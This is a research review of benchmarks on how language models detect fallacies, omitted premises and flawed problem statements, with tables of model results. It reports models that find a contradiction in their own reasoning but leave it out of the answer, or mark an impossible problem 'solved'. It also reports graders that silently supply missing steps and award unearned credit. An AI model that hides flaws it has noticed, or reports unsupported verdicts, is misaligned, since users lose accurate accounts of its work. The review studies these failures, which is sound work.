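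Singh and colleagues also looked at the fallacies that ModernBERT got wrong on CoCoLoFa's own test set. In 76.9% of these errors, it answered "none" instead of naming another fallacy. They conclude that detection fails on the benchmark while naming holds up. This result is weaker evidence than the comparison of matched and wrong-scheme arguments. "None" is by far the largest class, with about 40% of the comments, so classifiers would tend to choose it when they miss a fallacy anyway, and a crude classifier that only weighs word counts answered "none" in 97.1% of its errors. A statistical test that held each classifier's overall rate of "none" answers fixed still found that the pattern was unlikely to be chance.

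Researchers can build a better test without generating text. For the 2026 Touché competition on argument analysis, the organisers selected sound Reddit arguments that resembled particular fallacies. ModernBERT flagged 26.2% of them as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of ordinary fallacy-free Reddit comments and 42.9% of the matched arguments for Reddit. Selecting lookalikes makes the test harder, but less so than writing arguments that answer the scheme's critical question.

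### What general-purpose models did with the same arguments

ModernBERT was trained on CoCoLoFa and may have picked up its tendencies there. In August 2026 Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B, none of which they had trained on the task. The models had to reply with only a label from the list of eight fallacies plus "none". In a separate run, they had to answer yes or no to whether the argument contained a fallacy. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of sound items flagged, and the last two give the difference between them in percentage points.

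| Detector | Ordinary comments flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Difference, with list of names | Difference, yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6 | 58.9 | +42.3 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1 | 37.6 | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9 | 66.6 | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5 | 33.0 | +0.5 | −25.6 |

When given the list of names, all three models still tended to name the scheme. They gave matched arguments the name of the original fallacy 25 to 46 points more often than they gave it to wrong-scheme arguments. But they produced far fewer extra false alarms than ModernBERT, and Qwen produced none. With the yes/no question, the difference reversed, and the models flagged the matched arguments less often than ordinary comments.

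Language models therefore don't mistake a well-used scheme for a fallacy under every prompt. A list of fallacy names seems to encourage the mistake, because it gives a model that recognises an appeal to an expert the label "appeal to authority" but no label for a good appeal. Someone who only wants to know whether an argument is fallacious may do better to ask that without the list. But without knowing what share of fallacies the models detected with each prompt, we can't tell whether the yes/no question also led them to miss more.

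None of the three is a frontier reasoning model, and all ran with thinking switched off. Singh and colleagues suggest that the effect weakens as models become more capable. Sonnet 5 showed less of it than Haiku 4.5, but Qwen showed the least, and two Claude models are too few to establish a trend. It is still unclear how the strongest models would handle these arguments with thinking switched on. The gap in the benchmarks matters for those models too, because a high score on a test with almost no good appeals to experts can't show that a model accepts good ones.

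### Whether more reasoning helps

Earlier results on everyday fallacies are mixed. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) built SmartyPat-Bench from 502 posts on a Reddit forum for joke science questions. One poster asked why meteors always land in craters, as if the craters had been there first. The researchers mixed these posts with 502 sound sentences from ordinary web pages and tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025.

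All nine models missed almost no fallacies but raised many false alarms. Claude 3.7, for example, objected that the advice to start beginners on a flat board was too general. Reasoning models tended to raise more false alarms, and DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which had no reasoning training, had the best F1 scores for detection. The very low number of missed fallacies is less impressive than it looks, because a joke question differs from a sentence on an ordinary web page in many ways besides its logic.

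Xu and colleagues conclude that too many reasoning steps make models worse at detecting fallacies, while structured reasoning helps models name them. Their evidence for the first claim comes mostly from comparing different models. They varied the amount of reasoning within a single model only for Claude 3.7, which they ran with and without extended thinking.

Whether reasoning models name fallacies better than other models depends on how the names are scored. A model could list several fallacies for each post, and it gained points for correct names and lost points for wrong ones, with more weight on names near the top of the list. By this measure, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 beat DeepSeek V3. The order reverses if we count only how often the correct name appeared anywhere in the list. Averaged over eleven types of fallacy, o3-mini scored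 38% and GPT-4o 41%, while R1 scored 47% and V3 49%. The reasoning models' advantage therefore seems to come from putting the right name first and adding fewer wrong ones. On LOGIC, Papadopulos and colleagues found no advantage for reasoning models when the models were given only the list of names. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both scored 62.7%, and the reasoning model o4-mini scored 61.7%.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, April 2026) tested eleven models with a plain prompt and again with an added instruction to think step by step. The benchmark combines 46 tasks from 33 older datasets, and the models were compared on the five that concern argument reasoning, which include naming fallacies, spotting personal attacks and classifying argument schemes. The three models that scored best with the plain prompt did worse with the added instruction. Average F1 on the five tasks fell from 0.556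 to 0.465 for GPT-4.1, from 0.524 to 0.396 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.484 to 0.358 for Qwen3-32B. Some weaker models improved, such as Mistral-22B, which rose from 0.345 to 0.430.

Part of this drop has little to do with how well the models judge arguments. Qwen3-32B failed to finish its reasoning on 78% of the argument reasoning items, so it often gave no answer. Ajjour and colleagues also found that models failed to follow the instructions or had trouble with emotional language. Their result is a reason to be cautious about adding "think step by step" to a prompt, but it is weak evidence that careful thought makes a model worse at judging arguments.

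In mathematics, more reasoning helped on Hard2Verify, although GPT-5.5 at its highest effort sometimes treated harmless omissions in proofs as errors. That kind of objection is much easier to raise against everyday arguments, because nearly every general statement about beginners, diets or governments has exceptions, and a model that looks long enough will find one. Tests that ask models to name fallacies don't measure whether they can judge if an exception matters.

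### Resisting a fallacy in a debate

Someone may also use a fallacy to change a model's answer, without any hint that the model should look for flaws. *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) studied this with LOGICOM, a set of staged debates. GPT-3.5 played a persuader who argued for each of 200 claims on 100 controversial topics, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played the opponent. The persuader argued normally in one version, while in another a helper model rewrote the persuader's replies to include fallacies. At the end, a moderator model decided whether the opponent agreed with the claim.

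GPT-3.5 agreed with 29% of the claims after normal arguments and 37% after fallacious ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 37% and 67%. The paper's headline figures are increases of 41% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4, but the averages above give 28% and 81%. A third version used a helper that improved the arguments without adding fallacies. On 28% of the claims, the fallacious helper convinced GPT-4 and this one did not. The reverse happened on less than 1%.

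This result looks bad for GPT-4, but the study's design makes it hard to say what went wrong. Questions such as whether it should be legal to declaw a cat have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its position hasn't necessarily made an error. The fallacious helper's instructions also allowed it to use false information, so some opponents may have reasoned acceptably from claims the persuader had made up.

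Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, avoid the first problem by using factual questions. Their benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 questions and about ten fallacious arguments for each, one for every type of fallacy in the test. The procedure goes like this:

1. The model answers a question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The test continues only if it gives the right answer, oxygen.
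2. The model sees a bare false claim that the answer is silicon. If it accepts the claim, the test stops.
3. The model sees up to three arguments for silicon that use the same type of fallacy, for example that sand is mostly silicon dioxide and so silicon must dominate the crust. After each argument it answers the original question again.

The resistance score is the percentage of cases reaching the third stage in which the model still hasn't switched to the wrong answer after three arguments. An unsure answer counts as resisting. The table gives some scores for the set drawn from Natural Questions, one of four sets of questions. Equivocation means using a word in two senses as if they were the same.

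| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 14.9 | 42.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 69.6 | 19.3 | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 39.2 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 96.7 |

Larger Llama models resisted better overall, but equivocation still misled the largest one most of the time. GPT-4 did worst against appeals to authority on the first question set, but scored between 71% and 79% against them on the other three. Shen and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step on the first set. This raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2. The same kind of instruction hurt the strongest models in ArgBench but mostly helped GPT-4 here, where it had a fact to check the argument against.

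Shen and colleagues conclude that fallacies of distraction and distortion work better on models than fallacies of weak evidence. Equivocation and straw man (attacking a distorted version of the opponent's view) account for much of that result. Personal attacks and red herrings are in the same group, but Llama-3.1-405B resisted both about 90% of the time.

LoFa shares LOGICOM's second problem. To make the fallacies persuasive, Shen and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 invent false facts to support the wrong answer. The bare claim in the second stage contains none of these facts, so if a model gives in later, the cause may be the invented facts rather than the bad reasoning. An extra condition with the same facts in a well-formed argument would separate the two. A model can also resist the argument for silicon without noticing anything wrong with it, because it remembers that the answer is oxygen.

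There is no direct evidence on whether a model that can name a fallacy also resists it, because neither study asked a model to name the fallacy that had just changed its answer. The closest evidence is an observation by Payandeh and colleagues that GPT-3.5 could produce a personal attack or a false claim on request and then fail to recognise it when playing the opponent. This suggests that knowing what a fallacy looks like doesn't protect a model from it. The models in both studies are now old. LoFa appeared in July 2026, but its newest model is DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and it includes no reasoning models.

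### When people disagree about whether there is a fallacy

Many informal fallacies are matters of degree, but all these scores are based on the assumption that an argument either contains a fallacy or doesn't. Nobody can say exactly how many cases a generalisation needs before it stops being hasty, and whether a slippery-slope warning is sensible can depend on the country.

Yeh and colleagues hired two experts with doctorates in linguistics to label 237 CoCoLoFa comments. Their average agreement was 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.74 for the fallacy of dismissing a problem because worse ones exist, but only 0.27 for false dilemmas and 0.21 for hasty generalisations. On a sample of Reddit comments, agreement about hasty generalisations was slightly worse than chance. The experts still rated their confidence at about 4.5 out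 of 5 and seldom wanted more context. They seem to have applied different standards without doubting them.

Most of their disagreements were over whether a comment contained a fallacy at all, rather than which fallacy it was. ModernBERT's errors had the same pattern, which suggests another reading of the 76.9%. Some workers who had to write a fallacy may have written a reasonable argument instead, in which case "none" is the better answer but counts as an error. Singh and colleagues report that experts found 12 such comments among the 237.

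Disagreement can also explain some false alarms. When a model labels a generalisation hasty and an annotator doesn't, the model may be applying a stricter standard for evidence. However, ModernBERT flagged more than half of the 53 matched arguments that annotators had approved by majority vote, and the fallacy names it gave to the wrong-scheme arguments changed with the scheme. A stricter standard would explain more flags, but not why the names follow the scheme so closely.

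## Missing premises, cases and justifications

Many arguments, in proofs as well as in online comments, are flawed because they leave out a premise, a case or a justification, even though every sentence in them may be true. A hasty generalisation, for example, is weak because it lacks the evidence it needs.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, explain why such absences are hard to notice in an answer key. A reviewer can point to a wrong answer in the key, but to notice that a right answer is missing, they first have to think of it, which is the same work as writing the key. The models in the study, most of them open ones such as Qwen2.5, detected planted extra entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The models also objected to correct keys, so some of these detections were luck. After subtracting false alarms, the detection rate was 0.30 for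 extra entries and 0.09 for omissions, and the second figure is too uncertain to rule out zero.

Models can miss removed text even when they have the complete original for comparison. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5 (F1), Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, all three scored close to 99.5. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. Because the models had the original, doubt about whether the missing lines belonged there can't explain the low scores. However, these models are now old, and finding lines missing from a poem is very different from judging an argument.

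### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, made the comparison on reasoning, using short explanations of moral judgements, each about a picture and a sentence describing a social situation. GPT-4V wrote the explanations, and another model and two people confirmed that they were free of the errors under study. To introduce an error, the researchers made one small edit to an explanation. Suppose a man leaves a café with another customer's umbrella, and the explanation concludes that this is wrong.

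- For an omission, they deleted a sentence on which the verdict depends and smoothed over the join. The explanation would no longer mention whose umbrella it is.
- For a contradiction, they reversed such a sentence, so that it clashed with the rest. The umbrella would be the man's own in one line and the other customer's in the next.
- For an invention, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supports, such as a warning from the waiter.

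Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models that accept images did the same task: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models. Park and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments. One collected five verdicts on each of 50 explanations per type, and the other compared three wordings of the prompt. The figures in the table are percentages of explanations flagged.

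| Who checked, and how | No planted error | Omission | Contradiction | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 people | 15.5 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 66.3 |
| Six models, one call each | – | 30–68 | 70–94 | 50–88 |
| Five calls per explanation | – | 28.4 | 100 | 95.6 |
| Prompt: is there a factual or logical error? | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| Prompt with definitions of the three errors | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Prompt that also asks for missing premises | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

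The largest gap, 28.4% against 100%, comes from the five-call experiment, for which Park and colleagues don't name the model. The six models tested on the full set caught between 30% and 68% of omissions, a smaller gap in the same direction. Repeating the check helped little. For 58% of the omissions, none of the five calls flagged anything, so even rejecting on a single flag would have missed them.

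People did poorly too. They flagged 15.5% of the intact explanations, and an omission raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, while a contradiction raised it by over 50. Those who missed an error trusted the explanation about as much as those who had read an intact one.

Defining the three error types in the prompt raised the catch rate for omissions from 31% to 79% without raising the false alarm rate. The plain question asks about a "factual or logical error", and a reader can reasonably doubt whether a missing sentence is one. Much of the gap between omissions and contradictions therefore comes from the wording of the question. Asking directly for missing premises produced false alarms on half of the intact explanations, and Park and colleagues point out that this prompt helps only someone who already suspects an omission.

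They acknowledge that some of the deleted sentences may have been too obvious to mention. If the picture shows the other customer reaching for his umbrella, the explanation still works without the line about ownership. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, had the same difficulty with school-level word problems. He deleted a required calculation from worked solutions and had four small open models judge them. The models passed between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, flagged 4.7% of the solutions with a deleted step and 29.3% of those with an invented fact. But Madiraju had asked the models whether the answer follows. If a solution goes straight from three boxes of twelve pens at $2 each to a total of $72, the answer does follow, and a reader can supply the 36 pens. Madiraju therefore takes the rates to show that the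 models are insensitive to missing steps, which is a weaker claim than that they accept bad reasoning.

Models do notice omissions in some tasks. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), models that had to work out tax cases noticed missing facts but not contradictory ones. A model can't complete a calculation when a number is missing, but when facts contradict each other it still has a number to use.

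### An audit that had nothing to read

In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (September 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues found a large gap for a different reason. Their system, ARGUS, audits studies that estimate the effect of a policy by comparing places that adopted it with places that didn't. These studies depend on premises that their data can't fully prove, for example that emissions in both groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. ARGUS checks eleven such premises. For each one, it searches the paper for passages with the right vocabulary, asks a model whether any of them is relevant, and if so asks whether they adequately support the premise.

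The researchers wrote a short artificial study that supports all 11 requirements, and planted 33 flaws in it, one at a time. In 22 versions they rewrote a passage to describe a faulty design, and in the other 11 they deleted the supporting passage. With GPT-4o, ARGUS caught 86% to 91% of the rewritten passages over three runs, but only five of the 11 deletions (45%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 72%).

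All six missed deletions ended in the verdict "unknown" because the search had found nothing relevant, so GPT-4o was never prompted to judge the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues bypassed ARGUS's search and gave the model the now-empty section directly, it flagged all eleven deletions. An empty section under the right heading is a strong hint, but GPT-4o clearly could recognise missing evidence when asked. "Unknown" is also a much better failure than approval, because a human reader can see from it where to look.

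Other models behaved differently in the same system. Claude Opus 4.8 caught eight of the eleven deletions, but it also reported a problem with the untouched study in 18 of the 22 comparisons for rewritten passages. A checker can achieve a high catch rate for omissions by reporting that every text lacks something.

On real papers, the search caused the opposite mistake. A full-length economics paper nearly always contains a passage with roughly the right words, so ARGUS passed that passage to GPT-4o, which reported that the evidence was missing. In a trial on five papers, ARGUS gave a more severe rating than two human annotators in 25 of the 33 cases where it answered. To report an omission correctly, a checker has to establish that the piece is absent from the whole document, not just from the part it read.

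### How a checker fills the gap

In both of these studies, a checker could miss an omission by overlooking it. A checker can also supply the missing piece itself, which is called silent repair. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) found that models did this with definitions, which are simpler than arguments because only one phrase is involved.

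The researchers took definitions from an international standard for software terms and falsified 4,618 of them. In 2,678 they deleted a qualifying phrase, and in the rest they replaced words with related but wrong ones. Each model had to answer whether the definition was correct and explain why. For example, "standby redundancy" is the practice of keeping spare components switched off until a failure occurs in a primary component. The falsified version ends at "until a failure occurs", without specifying what has to fail. GPT-5.2 accepted it and explained that the spare starts up when the primary component fails. In "demand paging", a computer moves data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when needed. The researchers deleted the destination from this definition, and Opus 4.6 called it correct and put the destination back in its explanation.

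Laid out step by step, the repair goes like this:

1. The text leaves out something that it needs.
2. The checker recognises the idea and knows how it normally continues.
3. It restates the text with the missing piece in place.
4. It judges the restatement and reports the verdict as if it applied to the original.

The explanations show the third step and the final verdict. It is natural to infer that the restatement produced the verdict, but the explanations don't show this. The process also explains why knowledge can hinder checking. A checker that didn't know about demand paging couldn't have supplied the destination, and might have asked where the data goes.

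In 62% of the 50 wrong acceptances that the researchers read, Opus 4.6 had noticed the change and excused it in its explanation. A stricter instruction might fix this leniency, but it doesn't help when the model believes that the missing phrase was there.

It would be easy to make too much of these cases, because most of the models in the study had the opposite fault.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Deletions caught | Replacements caught |
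|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 94.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 37.8% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 22.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano, no reasoning | 32.9% | 87.2% | 96.0% |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning caught 94.4% of the deletions, but it also rejected 83.7% of the standard's unaltered definitions, so deleting a phrase raised its rejection rate by about 11 points. The increase was 23 points for Opus 4.6, although it seems much weaker in the middle column. Every model caught replacements more often than deletions. Of the 69 falsified definitions that all six models accepted, 62 had a phrase missing.

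Ejaz and colleagues also found 78 falsified definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the other models rejected. They suggest that reasoning can harm detection by giving background knowledge more influence. The evidence is weak, since a model that rejects five out of six correct definitions will reject some of those 78 whether or not it detects the errors.

Graders of proofs make similar repairs and call them charity. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a system that writes justifications for different grades and compares them. One student had applied Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone in one group with a different partner from another, to a wrongly defined graph of people and cupcakes. The justification for no points was that the theorem is meaningless on that graph. The justification for six points relied on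 the claim that the student "implicitly corrects" the definition halfway through, which nothing in the proof supports.

A conventional logic program can't silently add a missing premise. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each step of a derivation into formal notation, and a program called Prover9 then tested whether the step follows from the premises cited for it. This combination agreed with human experts on 98.8% of steps, while model judges agreed with them on 77% to 87%, even when given a reference solution. Silent repair can't account for all of that difference, and the translating model might itself add a premise.

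### Two ways to accept a bad proof

In April 2026 Naik and colleagues looked for silent repair in Olympiad proofs while comparing small open models with frontier ones. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two sizes of gpt-oss and two of Qwen3.5. The models judged proofs from three collections graded by human experts, using three prompts of differing strictness. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort.

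Nearly all of the gap between small and large models came from missed flaws. The small models' miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The researchers read the missed cases and found two patterns, both of which they illustrate with gpt-oss-120B.

In the first case, a proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the checker repeated the faulty reasoning as its own and approved it. In the second, a proof left part of a case analysis undone, and the checker made up the missing argument and approved the result. Only the second is silent repair, because in the first the checker repeated an error written in the proof instead of filling a gap. Naik and colleagues report that both patterns were common in all the models, but give no counts. Seed-OSS-36B's approval of a skipped case in Hard2Verify may be another example of the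 second.

The two patterns call for different remedies. The model caught the invalid inequality when a prompt called Logic Chain Verifier instructed it to list the premises of each step and check that the conclusion follows from them. Proof Repair, the prompt used for the missing case, casts the model as an editor who must ask of each step what would have to change if the step were wrong. If the model can name specific changes that the proof needs, such as adding a missing case or an extra hypothesis, it must reject the proof.

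The prompt makes good use of the model's bad habit of repairing proofs by having it treat any repair as evidence that the original is flawed. Given the proof with the missing case, the model would have to write out the case between 0 and 1, and would probably find that the claim fails there.

### Twelve prompts and 140 errors

Logic Chain Verifier and Proof Repair belong to a larger set of prompts, which Naik and colleagues built to find out whether small models lack the ability to detect these errors or have it but fail to use it. They selected 140 flawed proofs and 60 correct ones from a collection of proofs graded from 0 to 7. GPT-5 Mini, given the reference solutions and grading guidelines, described the error in each flawed proof. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, then wrote and revised prompts until gpt-oss-120B had found nearly every error using one prompt or another. A detection counted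 only if gpt-oss-120B, in a separate call, judged that the objection matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

The search ended with twelve prompts. One tells the model to look for claims without justification, another to try to refute each lemma with a small counterexample, and a third to start by assuming that the proof is wrong. Together they found all but 3 of the 140 errors according to the main account of the experiment, or all but 5 according to the paper's introduction. The best single prompt found 108. With the same prompts, the much smaller gpt-oss-20B produced objections to 137 of the flawed proofs and Qwen3.5-35B to 90. About 85% of each model's objections matched the described error.

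With the same weights, gpt-oss-120B missed more flaws under the ordinary grading prompt than under any of the other eleven prompts. So it had enough mathematical ability to recognise almost all of these errors, but often didn't apply it under the ordinary prompt. Its checks are shallow at least partly because of which parts of an argument it examines.

It's harder to say how large that part is. Counting an error as found when the model finds it with any of twelve prompts is the single-flag rule again, and it increases false alarms. With the strictest prompts, gpt-oss-120B rejected up to 37.3% of the correct proofs in the full collection of 1,000. Rejecting a proof whenever the model objected under any of the twelve prompts would reject at least that many correct ones. The error descriptions also came from a model, and the researchers checked only 15 of them by hand. Claude Code tuned the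 prompts on the same 140 proofs. It had instructions to keep them general, but the prompt about lemmas includes advice to watch for claims about cutting an edge from a tree and the sizes of the two parts. That advice very likely came from a particular problem in the set.

Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for a method that also accepts correct proofs. The resulting method uses twelve calls. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt, such as one that checks whether a proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses. A proof passes if at least eight calls approve it, so five objections are enough to reject it. The five general calls can therefore reject a proof if they all object, but a proof can't pass without approval from at least three specialised calls.

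On one of the collections, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and the share of proofs on which three repeated judgments agreed from 76.8% to 92.0%. On another, gpt-oss-120B with the method missed 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. GPT-5.2 at high effort missed only 5% of flaws there, so the method narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

The variety of the prompts seems to matter more than the number of calls. Twelve runs of the best single prompt didn't match the mixed set, which fits the poor results of majority voting on Hard2Verify. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt was hardly better than the ordinary one. A list of things to look for apparently does little if the model has to look for all of them in one reading. (Making the checker write out every step in full is another way to direct its attention.)

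### When a gap is a flaw

In two of the three collections, Naik and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if human graders had given it all 7 points. A 6-point proof may have nothing worse than an unjustified remark, but a checker that passed it would count as having missed a flaw. When the researchers also accepted 6-point proofs in one collection, most models' scores shifted, although the twelve-call method still helped. A sensible reader would presumably make some of the silent repairs seen in such experiments.

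Filling a gap in an argument is harmless only if the missing piece is true, and this rules out filling the gap in the missing-case proof. Graders then have to decide how much an author may leave to the reader.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, sets rules for judging proofs with missing steps or cases. Judges may accept a proof that skips a step which follows with little reasoning, or that misses an edge case which is easy to settle. They must reject one that calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious, or that leaves out heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method. The models were told not to skip steps, and judges are to assume that a model which calls a step trivial doesn't know how to derive it. This is harsher than the treatment most mathematicians get from their colleagues, but it makes sense here because a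 model can write "clearly" without being able to derive the step, and the judge has no other evidence that it could.

Models can overlook missing assumptions just as they overlook missing steps. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a problem about the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, which is a second graph with one point for each region of the first. The dual is always connected, so if the original graph is in two pieces, taking the dual twice can't give it back. A human expert gave half marks to proofs that never assumed the graph was connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9 out of 1, praised its structure and didn't mention the assumption. People usually picture a graph as connected, so it is easy to supply the assumption without noticing.

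One response is to assess gaps separately from other errors. The checking prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) distinguishes a "critical error", which breaks the chain of reasoning, from a "justification gap", where the conclusion may be right but the argument for it is incomplete. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge only whether a proof is complete, and instructs it to ignore correctness.

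A checker can misclassify a fatal error as a missing justification, which is a milder fault. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports this problem in its own grader, which runs on OpenAI's o3. When a proof relied on a false general claim, the grader often marked the claim as lacking justification and gave partial credit for a method that couldn't work. A checker that doesn't try to prove such a claim can only guess whether it is false or just unproved.

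Filling gaps in an argument does no harm as long as the checker writes down what it added. "Valid, given that no integer lies between 0 and 1" is a fair verdict on the integer proof, and a reader can easily see that the added premise is true. "Valid, given that x² ≥ x also holds between 0 and 1" would be a bad verdict on the other proof, but the reader could still test the added claim.

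## Flaws in the question that models work around

Most of the tests so far asked a model for a verdict on an argument. More often, people give a model a problem and want the answer, and the flaw is in the problem itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, use an example that goes roughly like this:

> A small library has 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish. Of all the books, 20% are in German. How many are in Spanish?

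If 10% of the books are in German, there are 50 − 25 − 5 = 20 Spanish books. If 20% are in German, there are 50 − 25 − 10 = 15. Both answers follow validly because the premises contradict each other, but neither argument is sound. A good reply points out the contradiction and may also give both answers.

The question about Spanish books asks for a number, so a model can easily answer it without addressing the contradiction. If the user had asked whether the problem makes sense, any reply would have to address it. To answer the original question well, a model has to detect the contradiction without being asked to look for it, and then mention it. A reply of "20" doesn't show whether the model missed the contradiction or detected it and didn't mention it.

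### With and without an instruction to check

Li and colleagues planted errors in mathematics problems ranging from primary-school to Olympiad level. They used four kinds of flaw:

- A new premise contradicts an existing one, as in the library.
- A new statement contradicts something that follows from several premises together.
- The problem is sound, but the model has to continue a partial solution that contains a wrong step.
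- The problem comes with a faulty solution, and the model has to answer a different question on the same topic.

Fifteen models answered 1,200 flawed problems, once as written and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The table shows the percentage of replies that pointed out the planted error, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
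| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 |

o4-mini had the lowest rate of all 15 models without the instruction and the second highest with it. Its silence on the unmodified problems therefore can't be due mainly to a lack of skill. Li and colleagues measured objections only on flawed problems, though, so we don't know how many sound problems the instruction would make a model reject.

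Models objected most often to direct contradictions and least often to wrong steps in solutions they had to continue. The result for unfinished solutions matters for checking arguments, because a model that builds on someone's half-finished proof is in the same position. The fourth kind of flaw is a less convincing test, because a model that correctly answers the new question has arguably done what the user wanted, even if it ignores the old mistake.

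### Flaws that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 detected a contradiction in a question but did not mention it in its answer. Mariah and her grandmother are knitting with yarn that comes in skeins of 364 yards. The problem gives the amount Mariah used as both a quarter of a skein, which is 91 yards, and 182 yards. Her grandmother used half a skein. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly returned to the conflict, concluded that the two statements contradicted each other, and set aside the quarter-skein figure. Its final answer was 364 yards.

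The lengths of the replies suggest that this is common. On the easier problems, R1's replies were 2.7 times as long when the premises were flawed as when they were sound. With the instruction to check, the difference was only 6%. In much of the extra text, R1 apparently tried to reconcile premises it could have reported as contradictory.

In August 2026, the same group measured the effect directly in *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,146 flawed questions, most of them with images. Some contradict their image, some lack an image or an instruction they need, and some ask for things nobody could know. The group tested 14 models, which on average objected to only a third of the questions. For five models, the researchers also examined the reasoning they wrote before answering.

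| Model | Flaw found in reasoning | Flaw mentioned in answer | Found but not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 32% | 37% |
| GLM-4.6V | 42% | 16% | 63% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 44% | 15% | 68% |

When a model's reasoning identified a flaw, its answer left that flaw out 46% of the time on average (last column). The five models differ little in how often their reasoning identifies a flaw, but they differ greatly in how often they tell the user. A panel of three models made these judgments, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample about whether a response had detected an error.

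### Impossible problems marked as solved

In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested 14 newer models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems (*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*). Each pair has a valid problem and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. Two independent solution methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million. The models received no hint that a problem might be flawed, and had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

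In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads on the beam lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts this end 2.84 mm below its starting position. Four models dealt with the reading in four ways:

- GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and chose "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then ignored the gauge, calculated the answers for a lifted end and chose "solved".
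- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation without questioning it.

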